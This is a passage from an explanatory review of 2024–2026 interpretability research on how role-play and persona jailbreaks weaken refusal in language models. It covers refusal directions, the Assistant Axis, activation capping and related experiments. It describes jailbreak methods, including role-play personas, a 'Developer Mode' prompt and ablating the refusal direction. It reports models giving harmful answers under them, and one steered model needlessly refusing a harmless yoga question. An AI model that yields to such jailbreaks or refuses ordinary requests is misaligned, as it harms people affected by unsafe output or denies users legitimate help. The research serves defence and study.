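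That essay mostly concerns models before safety training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to finished assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It also reports evidence against the strongest form of this view. A small share of a model's internal features, under 1% in one study, appears only after the later training, and some of these relate to refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also avoids continuing a document of instructions for making anthrax, even when the text contains no user or assistant. One explanation is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. Another is that some refusal isn't part of any character, in which case a new character would not remove it.

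If fiction hides the harm in a request, the difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests should shrink under role-play. If a persona displaces the Assistant, that difference should remain, but the model's internal representation of its character should change. Researchers can test both accounts in open-weight models, where they can read and alter activations.

### Directions and projections

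For every token, at each of its layers (successive stages of processing), a model computes a list of several thousand numbers. These activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for some property, researchers subtract one average from another, as Aziz and colleagues did for harm. With a set of prompts $A$ that has the property and a set $B$ that lacks it, the direction is

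$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is again the activations for prompt $x$. A prompt's projection, which measures how far along the direction it lies, is Aziz and colleagues' score divided by the direction's length:

$$\frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (4, 0). A new prompt at (4, 7) has a projection of 4 along this direction, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. The 7 has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

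A direction found this way might correlate with a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it has a causal role, researchers shift the model's activations along the direction (called steering) or remove their component along it, and check whether the behaviour changes.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal on separate examples. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the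 health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Two papers from 2026 qualify the "single direction" of the title. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found refusals that the usual direction does not capture. On Llama-3.2-3B, removing a direction derived from Arabic prompts reversed 51% of refusals in English. But removing the English direction reversed at most 2% of refusals when requests were in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, even though the model could read the requests.

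### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same kind of subtraction to study characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model discarded answers in which the model did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role.

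They then looked for the directions along which these points varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The most important one was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the same end as the consultants.

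The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations as the default assistant minus its average activations across all the roles it fully played. The axis seems to form before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers took two models that had only been pretrained and steered them towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed the phrase "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the idea that later training selects a character from those the model has already learned.

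#### Persona jailbreaks on the axis

Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from Shah and colleagues' jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% drew harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate significantly, and steering away raised it slightly.

Steering increased refusals only slightly, and only on some models. Usually the steered model still answered but gave harmless advice. In one example, a user asked Llama, which was playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and a boycott with it. Like several of Shah and colleagues' requests, this question is innocuous without the persona. The experiment is good evidence that steering weakens a harmful character, but weaker evidence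 that it restores refusals the character had removed.

In a second experiment, the model first played a role while answering something unrelated, then received one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often harmful answers followed. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from that end, the result depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally distant from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests, toxicity had similarly depended on the character.

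Characters also fade unless later messages reinforce them. Lu and colleagues followed a conversation in which a jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model immediately moved away from the assistant end, and questions about the broker's background moved it further. Requests for explanations and practical advice brought it back, until it refused a question about a fake passport in half of the reruns. In a larger set of ordinary conversations, the user's latest message predicted the model's position well. That may be why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded faster during everyday tasks than during interviews.

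#### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep the model from leaving the assistant's part of the axis. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection and changes the activations only when they fall below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one. If the projection is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 2 below $\tau$, the formula adds 2 units along the axis, which raises the projection to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap at several layers at once.

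On Qwen and Llama, the best cap settings cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The paper gives no capping results for Gemma. Since at least 65% of the jailbreaks worked without the cap, more than a quarter still worked with it. The researchers also seem to have chosen these settings using the same tests they report, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

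None of the four ability tests involves writing fiction. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped model still accepted the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. That is encouraging, but it is only one conversation, and a method that makes every character more like a consultant could easily make fictional villains less interesting.

Capping may also work badly outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions scored 0.969 against each other. English was the only language in which the model's default state lay above the limit calibrated on English. In the other 30, the cap would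 alter the model even when it was behaving as an ordinary assistant.

Yoo and colleagues also ran a harder test of steering, using requests that were unsafe in themselves. They combined these with AIM, one of the Jailbreak Chat role-plays that Wei and colleagues had tested, and translated both into each of nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear, useful help with the harmful request from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using an axis from English instead of the language of the request changed the rate by only about two points.

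### Is refusal computed but not expressed?

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how a persona and the refusal direction interact in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to be a forthcoming expert with instructions to be evasive. They then strengthened this direction while the models answered the 313 StrongREJECT requests, none of which contained a persona prompt. They identified refusals with a keyword check, counted any other answer as harmful if either of two judges flagged it, and called the rest "degenerate".

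| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Harmful | Degenerate | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.013 |
| Persona strengthened | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 0.070 |
| Persona strengthened, then removed at the same point | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.017 |
| Persona strengthened, then removed further on | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 0.060 |
| Persona strengthened, then a random direction removed further on | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 0.073 |

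On Qwen the effect was smaller, with refusals falling from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li conclude that the altered model still computes a refusal but does not express it. They build on earlier work that divides refusal into three stages: the model detects harm, gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and turns the result into words. The persona and refusal directions were nearly at right angles (a cosine of −0.18 in Llama, where −1 would mean exact opposites), so strengthening one does not simply cancel the other. Removing the persona component brought refusals back, which suggests that the information needed to refuse was still there. Adding to the refusal direction late in Llama's processing also restored some refusals, while adding to it early restored almost none, which supports the same conclusion.

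The restoration of refusals to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed the persona component at the point where they had just added it, which largely undoes the change. Removing it later is a better test, because the model has already processed the altered activations. This restored refusals to 85.9%, or to 49.8% when they removed it later still.

Where they added the persona also biases the test towards their conclusion. They added it after the stage where the refusal signal forms, so it could hardly have stopped the signal from forming. A persona prompt is part of the input from the first layer onwards and might interfere much earlier. Because the evasive instructions included telling the model to refuse, the "persona" direction probably contains some refusal.

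The comparison between early and late additions also has a problem, because the early addition probably damaged Llama's answers. One judge rated 98.1% of them unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their claim on the removal experiments.

It is also unclear how harmful the altered model's answers were. Their average StrongREJECT score was 0.07, but the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 41.9% of them as unsafe. The 56.2% of answers labelled degenerate were neither refusals nor, according to the judges, harmful. Zhong and Li describe such answers as typically incoherent or off topic, but the category probably includes deflections and other safe replies, since the altered Llama answered 50 harmless questions coherently and a quarter of the *unaltered* Qwen's answers fell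 into the same category. Whatever the category contains, refusals fell much further than harm rose, as they had with Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' persona prompts.

This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the character view. The compliant persona direction was nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Llama therefore stopped refusing without moving away from the assistant end of the axis. A model may be able to stop refusing by becoming a more compliant assistant, without taking on a different character.

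### What happens with real role-play prompts

Altering a model's activations is a substitute for giving it a persona prompt, and the two may work differently. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of actual role-play prompts on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without role-play, depending on the model and the collection of requests, and from 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over four role-play prompts.

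The researchers compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the words of the request and at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the answer. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as it was without role-play. The table shows the later layers of the three models that stopped refusing some requests but still refused others.

| Effect of the role-play | At the request | Where the answer begins |
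|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal kept | not given | 0.26–0.30 |

Most of the difference survived at the request, so the role-play had not hidden the harm there, but little of it was left by the point where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation", though they stress that they found a pattern, not the mechanism that would carry the information from one place to the other. Except on Gemma, the role-play prompts also lacked a standard system message that the plain requests had, which may account for some of the difference between the two sets of results.

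This is the best evidence against the idea that role-play works by making a request look harmless. It is less clear that the character causes the displacement. The researchers divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions for the answer, and tested every combination. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. Most of the effect seems to come from the scenario and the instructions, which conflicting goals would explain at least as well as a change of character.

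Chowdhury and colleagues also reversed the internal changes at the start of the answer. In the most successful settings this restored every lost refusal, but they had derived the correction from the same requests they tested it on. In later tests on separate requests, reversing the scenario's effect raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

Other research suggests that role-play changes a model's answers more than its internal representations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used classifiers that distinguish true statements from false ones based on the model's activations. Making a model speak as a historical figure through prompts, examples or fine-tuning did not substantially change how it represented truth. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, caused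 larger changes.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) further supports the character view. In a model fine-tuned towards an "evil" character, successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated that character's direction, while failed direct requests did not. However, only the jailbreaks produced harmful answers, so the content of those answers may explain part of the difference. The model had also learned the character in training, whereas a user of an ordinary chatbot has to supply one in the prompt.

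### One mechanism or several?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery tested whether all jailbreaks work in the same way inside a model by taking a direction from one type of jailbreak and applying it to others. If they do, a defence built against role-play might also stop ciphers and persuasion. Later papers cite this work as evidence that such directions transfer between types, and that jailbreaks succeed by making the model represent a request as less harmful.

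Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation covers every jailbreak. They cite one study in which the model represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, and another that found separate representations of harm and refusal. Some of this disagreement may depend on where in the text researchers measure, since Chowdhury and colleagues found a strong signal at the request and a weak one where the answer begins.

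Kumar and Ahuja's method explains one successful jailbreak at a time. It compares the jailbreak with the same request asked directly, which the model refused. It then finds the single internal concept, at a single token, whose replacement with the value from the direct request should move the answer closest to a refusal. After making that change, it recalculates and looks for the next one. On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about six changes was enough, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. (The researchers mostly counted a refusal as restored if the first token of the answer matched, so some of these answers might not have continued as refusals.)

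In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, a prompt puts the model in a "Developer Mode" and asks how to buy illegal firearms. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. The first strengthened a concept associated with harmful requests at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the same place Chowdhury and colleagues found the signal weakened. The second weakened a concept associated with harmless programming questions. They infer that the prompt both suppressed the signs of harm and made the request resemble ordinary coding. These interpretations are tentative, because a similar analysis of an earlier layer ended with a change that made no sense to Kumar and Ahuja.

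Even the parts of a single role-play prompt can act in different places inside the model. Chowdhury and colleagues found that in Llama, three attention heads in one layer most influenced the scenario's effect, while the effect of the instructions depended more on a different kind of component in an earlier layer.

Jailbreaks could have both shared and separate mechanisms if different prompts interfere with different early steps but all weaken the same later signal. This would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that many refusal directions act as one control. If Kirch and colleagues' classifiers had learned the early steps, it would also fit their frequent failure on types of jailbreak they had not been trained on. But nobody has traced several types of jailbreak through one model in enough detail to confirm this account.

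The answer could also differ in the most capable models. Lu and colleagues' three models were the largest they had the resources to study, and none was a frontier model or reasoned before answering. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on hosted models such as Claude or GPT-6, because only the developers can read the models' activations.
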